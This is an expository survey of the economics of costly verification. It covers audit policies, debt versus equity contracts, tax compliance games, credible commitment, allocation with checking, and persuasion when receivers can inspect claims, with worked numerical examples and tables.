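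By the revelation principle, this rewriting is always possible. For any set of rules, one can work out each person's best lie, then write new rules that give a person who tells the truth whatever that lie would have brought. Nobody has a reason to lie under the new rules, and everyone ends up where they would have been under the old ones. Townsend proved a version of this for his own contracts. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), published as lecture notes, describes the benefit as turning a problem in game theory into one in decision theory. A researcher looking for the best contract can search only among the truthful ones, without predicting how people would misreport under the others.

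The rewriting works only if the designer of the rules can change the payments as well as the audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents simulations in which the auditor chooses how often to check each report, but the payment for each report is fixed. With three types of people, the best audit policy sometimes lets the lowest type pass as the middle one. In one set of simulations, raising the middle type's payment eventually led the lowest type to misreport. Further increases then reduced auditing of the top report and raised overall welfare. Stopping every lie would have cost more than it was worth, and the auditor could not change the payments to give people the same result for reporting honestly.

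The principle also requires the lender to keep its promise and pay for audits that will expose no lies. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, a set of lecture notes, says that debt minimizes monitoring costs but is not efficient after the fact.

### Checking some low reports instead of all of them

So far, every report has been either audited with certainty or not audited at all, which is more checking than deterrence requires. In the one-shot game, where the gain from deception was 1 and the penalty was 4, an inspection rate of 20 percent made lying unprofitable. A receiver who promises to check one in five low reports therefore deters lying as well as one who checks them all, at a fifth of the cost.

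Townsend illustrated this problem with a simple example in the same paper. A project's income is either high or low, and the lender audits every report of low income. A borrower who falsely reports low income is certain to lose everything, which is much worse than making the agreed payment. The lender can therefore audit slightly less often and the borrower will still tell the truth. Skipping those audits saves resources and leaves nobody worse off.

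Suppose a project earns either 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, the loan is 0.3 and an audit costs 0.1. If the lender audits every report of 0.1, it breaks even by charging 0.6 when the project succeeds. If it audits half of those reports, it breaks even by charging 0.55. A successful borrower who lies is then equally likely to lose everything or to pay only 0.1, which leaves 0.45 on average, the same as telling the truth. Halving the audits raises the borrower's average profit from 0.2 to 0.225.

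Townsend remarked that random checking was common in practice. Government bank audits came at somewhat random times, companies monitored their own divisions in this way, and the US tax authority reportedly chose some returns at random. His model excluded random audits, and he called this restriction perhaps the most troublesome assumption in the paper.

### How far a large penalty can replace audits

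If an audit rate of 20 percent is enough with a penalty of 4, then 1 percent is enough with a penalty of 99. A receiver that can impose any penalty can bring the audit rate as close to zero as it wants. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies this trade-off and calls its two extremes "Verify-All" and "Huge-Penalty". Townsend noticed that if a borrower could suffer without limit, the cost of verification would fall almost to zero. Caltech's article gives an extreme example of the same reasoning, a tax system that tortures and hangs cheats and so needs very few auditors.

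Economists usually rule this out by assuming limited liability, which means nobody can lose more than they have, so the harshest penalty is to take everything. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a principal, such as a tax authority or a plundering warlord, who wants to extract money from people without knowing how rich they are. The principal can use only money as an incentive and may never pay anyone more than it has received from them. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, rederive these results by a different method. In their version, a person makes an advance payment and thereby claims to own nothing else. If an audit finds more, the principal seizes all of it.

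Seizing everything is the best policy because a harsher penalty lets the principal audit less often and has no other effect. Nobody ever suffers the penalty when every report is truthful and audits make no mistakes.

Limited liability sets a minimum audit rate. Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, proved that random audits cannot bring the cost of verification close to zero. Some economists had suspected that they could, perhaps by combining very rare audits with enormous rewards for people found to be truthful. Let p(y) be the inspection rate for reports of income y. A borrower with income x who reports y loses x if audited and otherwise pays at most y, so lying costs at most p(y)x + y on average. The lender cannot make honesty cost more than that, or the borrower would lie.

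In the loan example, income averages 0.5 and the lender needs at least 0.3 on average. Therefore 0.3 can be no more than 0.5p(y) + y, which means that

p(y) ≥ (0.3 − y)/0.5.

The lender has to audit at least 60 percent of firms that report no income and at least 30 percent of those that report 0.15. The minimum falls to zero at a report of 0.3. Averaged over all incomes, the audit rate has to be at least 9 percent. If the rate were close to zero, every firm could report no income and almost certainly pay nothing.

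With c = 0.1, by Snyder's bound, verification costs at least 0.009, or 4.5 percent of the project's value. Under the debt contract it costs 0.044, so at best random audits could save most of that cost. The true saving is smaller, because Snyder shows that no contract can reach the bound when every income in the range is possible.

### Rebates for people found to be truthful

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Mookherjee and Png studied taxpayers and policyholders who dislike risk. They found that in very general circumstances the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people found to be truthful. Border and Sobel reached the same conclusion for people who are indifferent to risk.

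A rebate for borrowers who pass an audit adds to the penalty's deterrent effect because it lets the lender charge more when it doesn't audit. Suppose a lender audits half of the borrowers who report an income of 0.1 and wants them to pay 0.05 on average. If it charges each of them 0.05, a borrower with an income of 1 who makes the same report loses everything when audited and 0.05 otherwise, or 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 on average. If it charges 0.1 and returns all of it to anyone who passes an audit, honest borrowers still pay 0.05 on average, but the liar, who never gets the rebate, loses 0.55.

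Kattwinkel and Preusser find that the principal should raise the rebate for audited people to the maximum before giving any discount to people it has not audited, because a discount without an audit also benefits liars. For the lowest incomes, the rebate alone is enough. At higher incomes, the principal may return the entire payment after a clean audit and also give a discount to people it has not audited.

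In the one-shot game, a bonus for honesty increased lying because it made the receiver less willing to check. The reward here does not have that effect because the receiver has already committed to an audit rate and cannot check less often in response.

Kim Border, one of the two economists behind the rebate result, did not expect it to become tax law. He told Caltech's magazine that it might be unfair for a government to "throw the dice" and reward some honest taxpayers but not others. He also doubted that legislators would pay people for doing what good citizens should do anyway. Only certain income classes would qualify, and legislators would have to work out which ones from the exact distribution of incomes, a calculation that is easy to get wrong. In the United States, the tax authority controls only the audit rate, while Congress sets taxes and fines with other goals in mind.

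### Why low reports need more audits

Border and Sobel found that audit rates should fall as the reported amount rises. A lower report is tempting to more people, since everyone with a higher income could gain from it, and it saves each of them more. According to the article in Caltech's magazine, this applies within a class of similar taxpayers. It doesn't imply that a tax office should audit poor people more than rich ones, since a low reported income is more suspicious from a surgeon than from a student.

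The debt contract is an extreme version of this pattern, since every report below D is audited and none above it is. Under Border and Sobel's schemes, the audit rate declines gradually. The question is harder when people are risk-averse, and Mookherjee and Png examine whether the audit rate, the tax and the income left after tax should all rise or fall steadily with income.

### The trouble random audits cause for debt

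Townsend's argument for debt started from the point that reports with no risk of an audit must all require the same payment. If every report carries some risk of an audit, payments can rise with income across the whole range. A lender can then take a share of a firm's profits, as a shareholder does, without auditing every firm.

Without random audits, sharing income is expensive. If an audit costs c = 0.1, a lender who takes a fixed share of income and audits every report needs 80 percent of income to break even. The firm then makes an average profit of 0.1, compared with 0.156 under debt.

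Kattwinkel and Preusser give formulas for the lowest audit rates that support a given schedule of payments. A lender that audits at those rates and takes a fixed share of income on average breaks even with a share of about 67 percent. The table compares this contract with debt at c = 0.1.

| Reported income | Debt: audit rate | Debt: payment | Share: audit rate | Share: payment without an audit | Share: payment after a clean audit |
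| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.30 | 53% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.44 | 13% | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.44 | 0% | 0.67 | |

A firm that has earned 1 and reports 0.3 has a 53 percent chance of losing everything and a 47 percent chance of paying 0.3. Its average loss would be 0.67, the same as it would pay if it told the truth. Across all incomes, the lender audits 36 percent of firms under this contract, compared with 44 percent under debt, and the firm's average profit is 0.164, compared with 0.156. The best random contract may be better still.

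The saving here is small, but it shows that debt is not the best contract once the lender can randomize audits. A risk-averse firm would gain more, because under the share contract it pays less in bad years and more in good ones. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, conclude that with perfect audits the best contract for a risk-averse entrepreneur usually resembles equity.

Debt does pass a weaker test, which Kattwinkel and Preusser call efficiency. A scheme is efficient if no other scheme collects at least as much at every income and audits every report no more often, while doing strictly better on at least one of these counts. Among schemes that never randomize, debt contracts are the only efficient ones. The share contract does not beat debt by this standard because it collects less from poor firms. Whether a lender should choose debt then depends on how likely each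 income is and how much audits cost.

A contract can also combine features of debt and profit sharing. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, consider the sale of an asset such as a patent license. The buyer privately learns how much the asset earns, and the seller can pay to audit the buyer. In the auction that raises the most revenue, the winner pays a fixed percentage of income up to a cap, and bidders who offer more cash get a lower cap. The royalty resembles a share of profits below the cap and is flat above it, as in a debt contract.

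Firms do borrow, so economists have looked for reasons why lenders might not randomize audits. Duncan and Nolan point to mistakes by auditors. Deterring a lie worth 1 takes a penalty of 4 if 20 percent of reports are audited, and a penalty of 19 if 5 percent are. Suppose audits wrongly contradict 2 percent of the honest reports they check. An honest sender then has a 1 in 250 chance of losing 4 at the higher audit rate, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 19 at the lower rate. The average losses are similar, at 0.016 and 0.019, but a person who dislikes risk would much rather face the smaller penalty.

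Honest borrowers therefore want moderate penalties, which deter lying only if audits are frequent. Duncan and Nolan show that when audits are sufficiently unreliable, the best contract is again a debt contract, in which the lowest reports are always audited and the rest never are. In their model, the best contract depends largely on how accurate audits are. Firms share profits with their investors when audits are accurate, even if each audit is expensive, but borrow less and use ordinary loans when audits are inaccurate. Borrowing levels, interest rates and default rates in their simulated debt contracts are broadly similar to real ones.

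This explanation reverses the case for seizing everything a liar owns. That policy had no downside only because the penalty never fell on an honest person. The explanation also partly resolves Townsend's dissatisfaction with his own theory. He thought it might fit closely held firms but could not explain why large companies have both debt and publicly traded shares. Duncan and Nolan can explain either kind of finance, depending on the quality of the audit. Stefan Krasa and Anne Villamil had earlier derived audits that happen with certainty in a different way, by dropping the assumption that the lender can bind itself to an audit it would rather skip.

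## When the promise to inspect is not credible, and when lies cannot be fined

If audits keep every borrower honest, they expose no lies, so a lender would rather skip them once borrowers have reported. A court could enforce the lender's promise to audit, but only if it could tell when the lender had broken it. The court can easily tell if the contract requires an audit of every low report. But if the contract requires an audit of only one in five, a lender who skips an audit can always say that this borrower was one of the four not chosen.

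Public agencies often can't make such promises. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its emission standards are law, but Congress votes on its enforcement budget every year. The agency can't promise to audit a fixed share of firms because it doesn't know how many inspectors it will have.

### What a binding promise is worth

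In the one-shot game with the earlier numbers (g = 1, f = 4, r = ℓ = 1, c = 0.3 and perfect checks), a receiver that can commit to an inspection rate announces one just above 20 percent, and no strategic sender lies. The receiver's only cost is the checks, about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per encounter.

A receiver whose announcements are not binding loses 0.15 per encounter, as before. It makes the same number of checks as a receiver that can commit, so the 0.09 that commitment saves comes entirely from preventing lies.

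In general, a promise that deters every lie is worth

(c/d) × [ℓ/(r + ℓ) − g/(g + f)]

per encounter. A higher penalty makes it more valuable. If f rises from 4 to 8, the committed receiver can cut its inspection rate to 11 percent and its costs to 0.033, while the uncommitted receiver still loses 0.15. The formula can also turn negative. If exposing a lie brings in 10 instead of 1, the receiver does better by catching liars than by deterring them.

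### Tax returns without a binding announcement

A tax office that promises to audit only reports below a cutoff will find that promise especially hard to keep, because all the false returns report exactly the cutoff, where it has promised not to look. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) regarded such announcements as "empty threats". In their model, the office reads each return and then decides whether an audit is worth the money.

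A taxpayer in this model has either a high or a low income. Some people report truthfully out of habit, and the rest lie when they expect to gain. Nobody gains by overstating an income, so the office audits only low reports. It wants to maximize revenue after audit costs, and it collects both the unpaid tax (g) and the fine (f) when it exposes a lie. An audit therefore breaks even when a share c/(g + f) of low reports is false, which is 6 percent with the numbers above. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the office audits a share g/(g + f) of low reports, or 20 percent.

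Roscoe Egger, who then headed the IRS, believed that fewer and fewer Americans were complying out of habit. In the model, such a decline usually has no effect on total evasion or revenue. Suppose half of all taxpayers have high incomes. For 6 percent of low reports to be false, about 6.4 percent of high earners must lie. Each strategic high earner lies with a probability of 6.4 percent if all high earners are strategic and 12.8 percent if only half are, so the total is the same. The number of strategic high earners matters only if they make up less than 6.4 percent of high earners, because the office then never audits and every strategic high earner lies.

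Graetz and colleagues called this conclusion provocative and warned against basing policy on it. The conclusion can fail, for example, if an increase in strategic taxpayers leaves the tax office without the budget for all the audits it wants.

More expensive audits lead to more audits in this model. When the cost of an audit, c, doubles, the office still checks 20 percent of low reports, but more high earners file low reports, so total audits rise from 10.6 to 11.4 percent of all returns. Audits can also cost taxpayers money, since even an honest one may have to hire an accountant. That cost lowers the audit rate without changing the amount of lying, because the prospect of an audit now deters liars more. A more complicated tax code probably raises costs for both the office and taxpayers, which would increase evasion and reduce the chance that any given low report is audited.

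Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, allow for many levels of income. The sharp cutoff then disappears, and the tax office puts steadily less effort into checking reports of higher income. Within a group of similar taxpayers, those with higher incomes hide less. But across groups, people in occupations with more opportunities for high income hide more and face closer investigation.

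### Leaving the auditor something to find

The parties to a private contract can choose terms that make audits worthwhile. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, considers a buyer who doesn't know a producer's costs and can't commit to an audit. The contract must give the producer a reason to comply and the buyer a reason to check. In the best contract, the buyer audits more often than a committed buyer would and tolerates some noncompliance. The producer earns no information rent, the extra profit from knowing something the buyer does not. A high-cost producer's output is higher than it would be if the buyer knew its costs. In the standard model without audits, its output is lower, because the buyer orders less to discourage false claims of high costs.

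A debt contract gives the lender a reason to audit even when nobody lies. In the earlier loan example with an audit cost of 0.1, a firm that fails to pay reveals only that it earned less than the 0.44 it owed. Such a firm earns 0.22 on average, so a lender who pays for an audit and takes all of that income gains 0.12 on average.

The contract with random audits and a share of profits has no such protection. Under that contract, a lender that received a report of 0.3 would collect 0.30 without an audit. If it audited, it would keep 0.11 after the promised rebate and pay 0.1 for the audit, leaving 0.01, so no lender would audit voluntarily.

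Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, generalize this contrast. Simple debt is the best contract when commitment is limited, and random contracts are best when both sides can bind themselves. In their model, the borrower sees the income and decides how much to pay. The lender sees the payment and decides whether to go to court, which is costly for both.

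Before the lender decides whether to go to court, the borrower and lender can also renegotiate. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, explains why this favors debt. A borrower can offer a larger payment if the lender stays out of court, and both gain from avoiding the legal costs. If payments varied with income, the lender would learn something about the borrower from each payment, which could lead to a new bargain. Under debt, all solvent borrowers pay the same amount, so the lender learns as little as possible.

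The result holds only if the court leaves a bankrupt borrower with a little money and the lender's average recovery in bankruptcy, after all legal costs, exceeds the lowest possible income. A settlement that every bankrupt borrower could afford would then be too small to keep the lender out of court. When the result holds, it removes Townsend's most troublesome assumption, the ban on random audits, because the parties would choose not to use them.

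### Paying someone else to audit

A receiver that may not carry out the audits it promises can hire someone who will. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can commit to the totals of its audit policy but not to the details, because no public record shows how it divides its audit budget. If the government keeps control of the audits, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can do as well as with full commitment by delegating the audits to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals.

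Suppose an audit costs the manager 0.3, and the government pays 0.31 per audit for up to one return in five, with no bonus for finding evasion. The manager carries out the audits even though every return is true. The government still has to honor the manager's contract, but that promise is easier to enforce because anyone can count the audits.

Committing to an audit policy is harder when there are many auditors, each too small to affect the totals. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, point out that auditors paid according to the evasion they uncover will audit returns at or above the cutoff, even though the best policy requires them not to. But auditors who receive no reward will do no work.

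Di Porto and colleagues then examined audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labor taxes. The data were consistent with inspectors trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. In a simulation, switching to a binding cutoff policy raised revenue by only about 5 percent, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80 percent of the theoretical maximum. They had no random audits and inferred the evasion of unaudited firms from their model, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. Still, it suggests that a tax office can lose much less from being unable to commit than the receiver in the one-shot example, whose losses were two and a half times as high without commitment.

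A hired auditor may also take bribes. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor can be useless if the person being audited can easily corrupt them. Even very stiff penalties for fraud then do not make auditing worthwhile. Khalil and Lawarree see this as a reason to want independent external auditors.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, proposes a different kind of intermediary. The agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it remains unsure about the agent and may still find an audit worth its cost. An inspector who expects to meet the same people again may need none of these arrangements, since breaking a promise today could make those people doubt the next one.

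### Senders who can walk away

A buyer cannot fine a supplier for lying if the supplier is free to refuse the contract after an inspection. The worst the buyer can do is leave the liar with no profit. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, study this problem for a buyer such as a defense department that checks a contractor's costs before awarding a contract. The buyer's best policy is to pay an uninspected supplier exactly its reported cost, and to pay a bonus to an inspected supplier whose report turns out to be true.

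Suppose a supplier can make a unit for 1 but could claim a cost of 2, and the buyer inspects a quarter of suppliers whatever they report. The lie earns 1 if no inspection follows, or 0.75 on average. To match that gain, the buyer must pay honest suppliers a bonus of 3 when it inspects them, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. But once an inspection confirms the cost of 1, the buyer would rather not pay the bonus.

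Ahmadzadeh's 2026 paper studies this problem in a setting without money. A regulator sets a limit on a firm's emissions. The firm can accept the limit or shut down, and a shutdown leaves both sides with nothing. Only the firm knows the strictest limit under which it could operate. The regulator would like to impose exactly that limit, but every firm wants a looser one, so clean firms are tempted to pass as dirty ones. The regulator can learn a firm's strictest workable limit through a costly inspection.

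Suppose first that the regulator can commit both to an inspection policy and to the limits that will follow. It gives the cleanest firms a common limit and doesn't inspect them. It inspects firms in the middle range at random, and a firm that reported truthfully gets a looser limit if it was inspected than if it wasn't. The looser limit works like the supplier's bonus because a liar never receives it. The dirtiest firms get a limit they will refuse, since the regulator would lose more than it gained by accommodating them.

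The regulator can't easily commit to the extra slack, because it has just learned that the firm could manage with less. Ahmadzadeh therefore asks what happens if the regulator can commit only to limits or only to inspections.

If the regulator can commit only to limits, the best outcome has no random inspections. Suppose the strictest workable limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A firm whose limit is x is worth 1 − x to the regulator, minus the square of any slack the firm receives, and an inspection costs 0.16. The regulator then treats firms as follows.

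| Strictest workable limit | Inspection | Limit the firm receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.4 | Never | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.84 | Always | Its own strictest workable limit |
| 0.84 to 1 | Never | One it refuses |

Raising the cutoff above 0.4 would save on inspections but give more slack to all the cleaner firms. These two effects balance at 0.4. Firms above 0.84 are worth less than the cost of inspecting them.

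Firms in the middle group ask for an inspection, and the others decline. To make its inspections credible, the regulator commits to an impossibly strict limit for any firm that asks for an inspection and doesn't get one. The firm would refuse that limit and the regulator would get nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. As with an unpaid debt, the inspection is useful even though nobody has lied, because a request shows only that the firm is between 0.4 and 0.84, and the regulator needs to know where in that range it falls.

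Random inspections can't improve on this. A regulator that is free to skip an inspection will randomize only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not. It would then do equally well by always inspecting, and clean firms would have less to gain from imitating dirty ones. In Khalil's model, however, the producer has already acted by the time the buyer decides whether to audit, so the buyer can't use this approach and audits remain random.

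Committing only to inspections is no better than committing to limits, and sometimes worse. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, which required independent verification of emissions. But governments gave in to industry and handed out so many free allowances that their price fell almost to zero.

In the model, the dirtiest firms also decline inspection, and the regulator may be tempted to loosen the common limit so that they can operate. To remove this temptation, it may have to inspect some firms that aren't worth the cost of inspecting, so that the dirtiest firms still uninspected aren't worth accommodating. In the numerical example, the temptation is too weak to matter because the loss from loosening the limit for clean firms would far exceed the value of the dirtiest firms.

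If even the dirtiest firm is worth inspecting, the regulator does as well by committing only to grant every requested inspection as it would by committing to limits. Firms can still sort themselves in this way when the regulator can't commit to anything, but only if inspections are reliable. Ahmadzadeh contrasts this with a 1989 model by Banks, in which inspections sometimes fail. Senders who should decline an inspection then request one, hoping it will reveal nothing, and their messages stop conveying any information.

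### One prize and several candidates

A dean with one job slot to give to a department can't sensibly fine a department for exaggerating its needs, or sell the slot to the highest bidder. The dean can only punish exaggeration by giving the slot to another department. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out the best policy for such cases. In their model, each candidate wants the prize and privately knows how much the receiver would gain by awarding it to them. The receiver can check a candidate at a cost and can commit to a rule.

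If the receiver believed the highest claim, everyone would claim the maximum. Always checking the candidate with the highest claim would keep everyone honest, but it wastes money when all the claims are low. The receiver can instead pick a favorite in advance. If no other candidate's claim exceeds a threshold, the favorite gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the receiver checks whoever's claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and awards that candidate the prize if the claim is true.

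Nobody gains by lying under this rule. A rival who exaggerates enough to win faces a check and loses the prize. The favorite's claim matters only when a rival's claim exceeds the threshold, and then the favorite can't win without a check either.

Suppose two candidates are each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and checking either one costs c. Giving the prize to the favorite without a check is worth 0.5 on average. If the rival's value is x, the higher of the two values is (1 + x²)/2 on average, so checking the higher claim is worth (1 + x²)/2 − c. The two options are equally good when x²/2 = c. The receiver therefore checks when x is above √(2c), which happens with probability 1 − √(2c).

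| Inspection cost (c) | Threshold for the rival | Chance of a check | Average value after inspection costs | Average value if the receiver always checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.559 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.167 |

From c = 0.5 upward, the receiver never checks and the favorite always wins. Higher inspection costs reduce checking here, whereas they left the inspection rate unchanged in the one-shot game and raised it for loans. They send the prize to the wrong candidate more often but do not cause any lying. At c = 0.08, the favorite wins 58 percent of the time, although the two candidates are equally good on average.

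When candidates differ, the receiver tends to favor one who is better on average, whose value is less uncertain, or who is more expensive to check. A candidate can therefore benefit from being expensive to check. But the favorite may rarely win. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a favorite who is worth 1 on average and very expensive to check, facing a rival who costs almost nothing to check and whose value is spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.99. The favorite wins only slightly more than 1 percent of the time.

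Every optimal rule is a favored-agent rule of this kind or a random choice among several of them. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) later gave a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold. The credibility problem remains, because the candidate the receiver checks is always telling the truth.

### Taking back only part of the prize

Sometimes the receiver discovers the truth only after awarding the prize. A college can cancel the rest of a weak student's scholarship but can't recover the year already spent, and an employer who dismisses an unqualified worker has already paid some wages. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a receiver who learns the winner's true value for free but can destroy only a fraction of the prize. In one of its examples, a vendor tampered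 with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria, and the US Agency for International Development could bar the vendor from future contracts.

If the receiver can destroy half of the prize, a liar keeps the other half. The weakest candidate must therefore win at least half as often as the strongest, or it would do better by lying. As a result, the receiver has to give some prizes to candidates it knows to be weak.

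With enough candidates, the best procedure uses a shortlist. Everyone who claims to be above a certain bar gets onto it, along with a random fraction of the others, and the receiver picks a winner from it at random. For two candidates whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a penalty of half the prize, the best bar is 0.59, and candidates below it should make the shortlist 29 percent of the time. If neither candidate makes it, the receiver picks between them at random. An honest candidate below the bar wins 35 percent of the time. Lying would raise that to 71 percent, but the penalty would halve the value of winning, so the candidate would gain nothing by lying.

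The average winner is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 under a pure lottery, and adding more candidates doesn't help. If the receiver could destroy nine-tenths of the prize, the average would rise to 0.76, and adding candidates would help only up to the sixth. With fewer than six, the best procedure is to award the prize to the highest claim but set a floor and a ceiling on claims. Candidates above the ceiling all look the same, as do those below the floor. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that the favored-agent rule treats low claims similarly, but the receiver can still distinguish among the strongest candidates, because a receiver who checks before awarding the prize can deny a liar all of it.

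## Messages sent under the threat of inspection

A tax office can publish an audit rule before any returns arrive, but a customer reads an advertisement before deciding whether to check its claim, and usually can't fine the seller for exaggerating. Most models of this situation set the penalty (f) to zero, so the only consequence of being caught lying is that the receiver acts on what it has learned.

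Much depends on what the sender can commit to. In cheap talk, the sender commits to nothing and chooses its message after learning the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. In persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits in advance to how information is produced. For example, an online store might fix the formula that decides which products carry its "recommended" label and apply it however the products turn out.

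### A check that nobody uses

Suppose a receiver gains 1 by accepting a good project, loses 1 by accepting a bad one and gets nothing by rejecting. Three projects in ten are good. The sender wants every project accepted and commits to a rule for recommending them. The receiver sees whether the sender recommends a project, then accepts it, rejects it or pays c to learn whether it is good.

Let μ be the receiver's belief that a recommended project is good. Accepting it unchecked brings μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 on average. Checking first brings μ − c, because the receiver then accepts only good projects. Accepting unchecked is at least as good as checking when

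2μ − 1 ≥ μ − c, or μ ≥ 1 − c.

The sender therefore recommends every good project and adds bad ones until the share of good ones among the recommended projects falls to 1 − c. The receiver accepts all of these, so a project is accepted with probability 0.3/(1 − c). The sender would do worse with a rule that led to checks, because the receiver accepts a checked project only if it is good. Without the check, recommending that good project could have let the sender get some bad ones accepted too.

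| Inspection cost (c) | Belief needed for unchecked acceptance | Projects accepted, out of 100 | Bad projects accepted | Receiver's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 43 | 13 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

When a check costs c = 0.5 or more, the option to check no longer matters, because the receiver would rather reject a doubtful project than pay to check it. Below 0.5, the price of a check determines how many bad projects get through, even though the receiver never pays for a check. Counting inspections would therefore not reveal that deception is nine times as common at c = 0.5 as at c = 0.1.

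For c up to 0.5, the share of recommendations that are bad is exactly c. At that share, a check breaks even, as in the mixed equilibrium of the simple inspection game, but here the sender's commitment keeps deception at that level without any checks. Both sides benefit. Without recommendations, a receiver facing c = 0.1 would check every project and earn only 0.2.

It is debatable whether the sender is lying, since the rule is public and the recommended projects satisfy it. Eilat and Neeman (2023) argue that deception can be defined only relative to what the receiver expects. At c = 0.3, the receiver correctly expects 30 percent of recommendations to be bad. Still, when the sender recommends a bad project, the receiver's belief that it is good rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

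### Checks that can fail

The receiver never checks in this example because a check always reveals the truth, so the sender gains nothing by letting the receiver check a bad project. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) studies checks that reveal the truth only some of the time, so a bad project may pass.

Yang's example is a shopping platform that earns a commission on every sale. Product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the price is 0.6, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus the price. If customers can't check quality, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. The recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, which is just enough to sell them, so customers gain nothing on average. If customers can pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality nine times in ten, the platform's best rule becomes more complicated.

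| Quality | What the platform says | What the customer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.34 | No recommendation | Doesn't buy |
| 0.34 to 0.50, or above 0.92 | Recommended | Checks, and buys unless the check shows a quality below 0.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | Buy immediately | Buys without checking |

The platform mixes its best products with some of its worst so that customers won't check the group in between. A customer who unknowingly buys a product of quality 0.55 loses little, so a group isn't worth checking if even its worst products are close to the price in quality. Products between 0.34 and 0.50 are worth catching, so the platform keeps them out of that group and puts them with the very best products, which a check can't hurt. The check then fails to catch one in ten of the poor products.

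The platform sells 52 percent of its products under this rule, compared with 80 percent when customers can't check, and the average customer gains about 0.07. If checks never failed, the platform would recommend all products above 0.50 and sell half of them, and nobody would check. In Yang's model, the platform never gains from cheaper or more reliable checks.

### When cheaper checks leave everyone worse off

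Cheaper checks help the receiver in both examples. Matysková and Montes (2023) proved a similar result for persuasion problems with two states and two choices, under certain assumptions about how the receiver learns. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* finds exceptions when the sender must pay for the evidence it publishes and receivers have different inspection costs.

Suppose one project in ten is good, and each receiver loses 1 by accepting a bad project or rejecting a good one. The sender pays more for evidence that moves beliefs further (2.5 times the variance of the beliefs it produces). Inspection costs are at first spread evenly from 0 to 1, and then all of them halve. The paper's formulas give these results:

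| | Costs from 0 to 1 | Costs from 0 to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's evidence | Favors 20% of projects, half of them good | None |
| Inspection rate | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions | 5% | 8% |
| Receiver's average loss, including inspection | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Sender's average payoff | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At first the sender spends 0.1 on evidence. A check on a favored project is worth 0.5, so half the receivers check it and the other half accept it unchecked. When the cost of checking halves, every receiver would check, and acceptances would fall to 10 percent. That would only just cover the cost of the evidence, so the sender publishes none. Receivers then check twice as often as before but make more mistakes, because the extra checks don't replace the lost evidence.

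In other cases the sender gains from cheaper checks. A receiver who would have rejected a project may instead check it, find that it is good and accept it, so the sender gets that acceptance without paying for evidence.

Sharing the results of checks can reduce checking and still leave receivers better off. Suppose two receivers each believe that a project is good with probability 0.45, and their inspection costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. If they keep their findings private, each checks with probability 0.9. If they share every finding, each hopes to learn from the other and checks with probability 0.47. The probability that a given receiver learns the truth then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, but the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.18 because both spend much less on checks.

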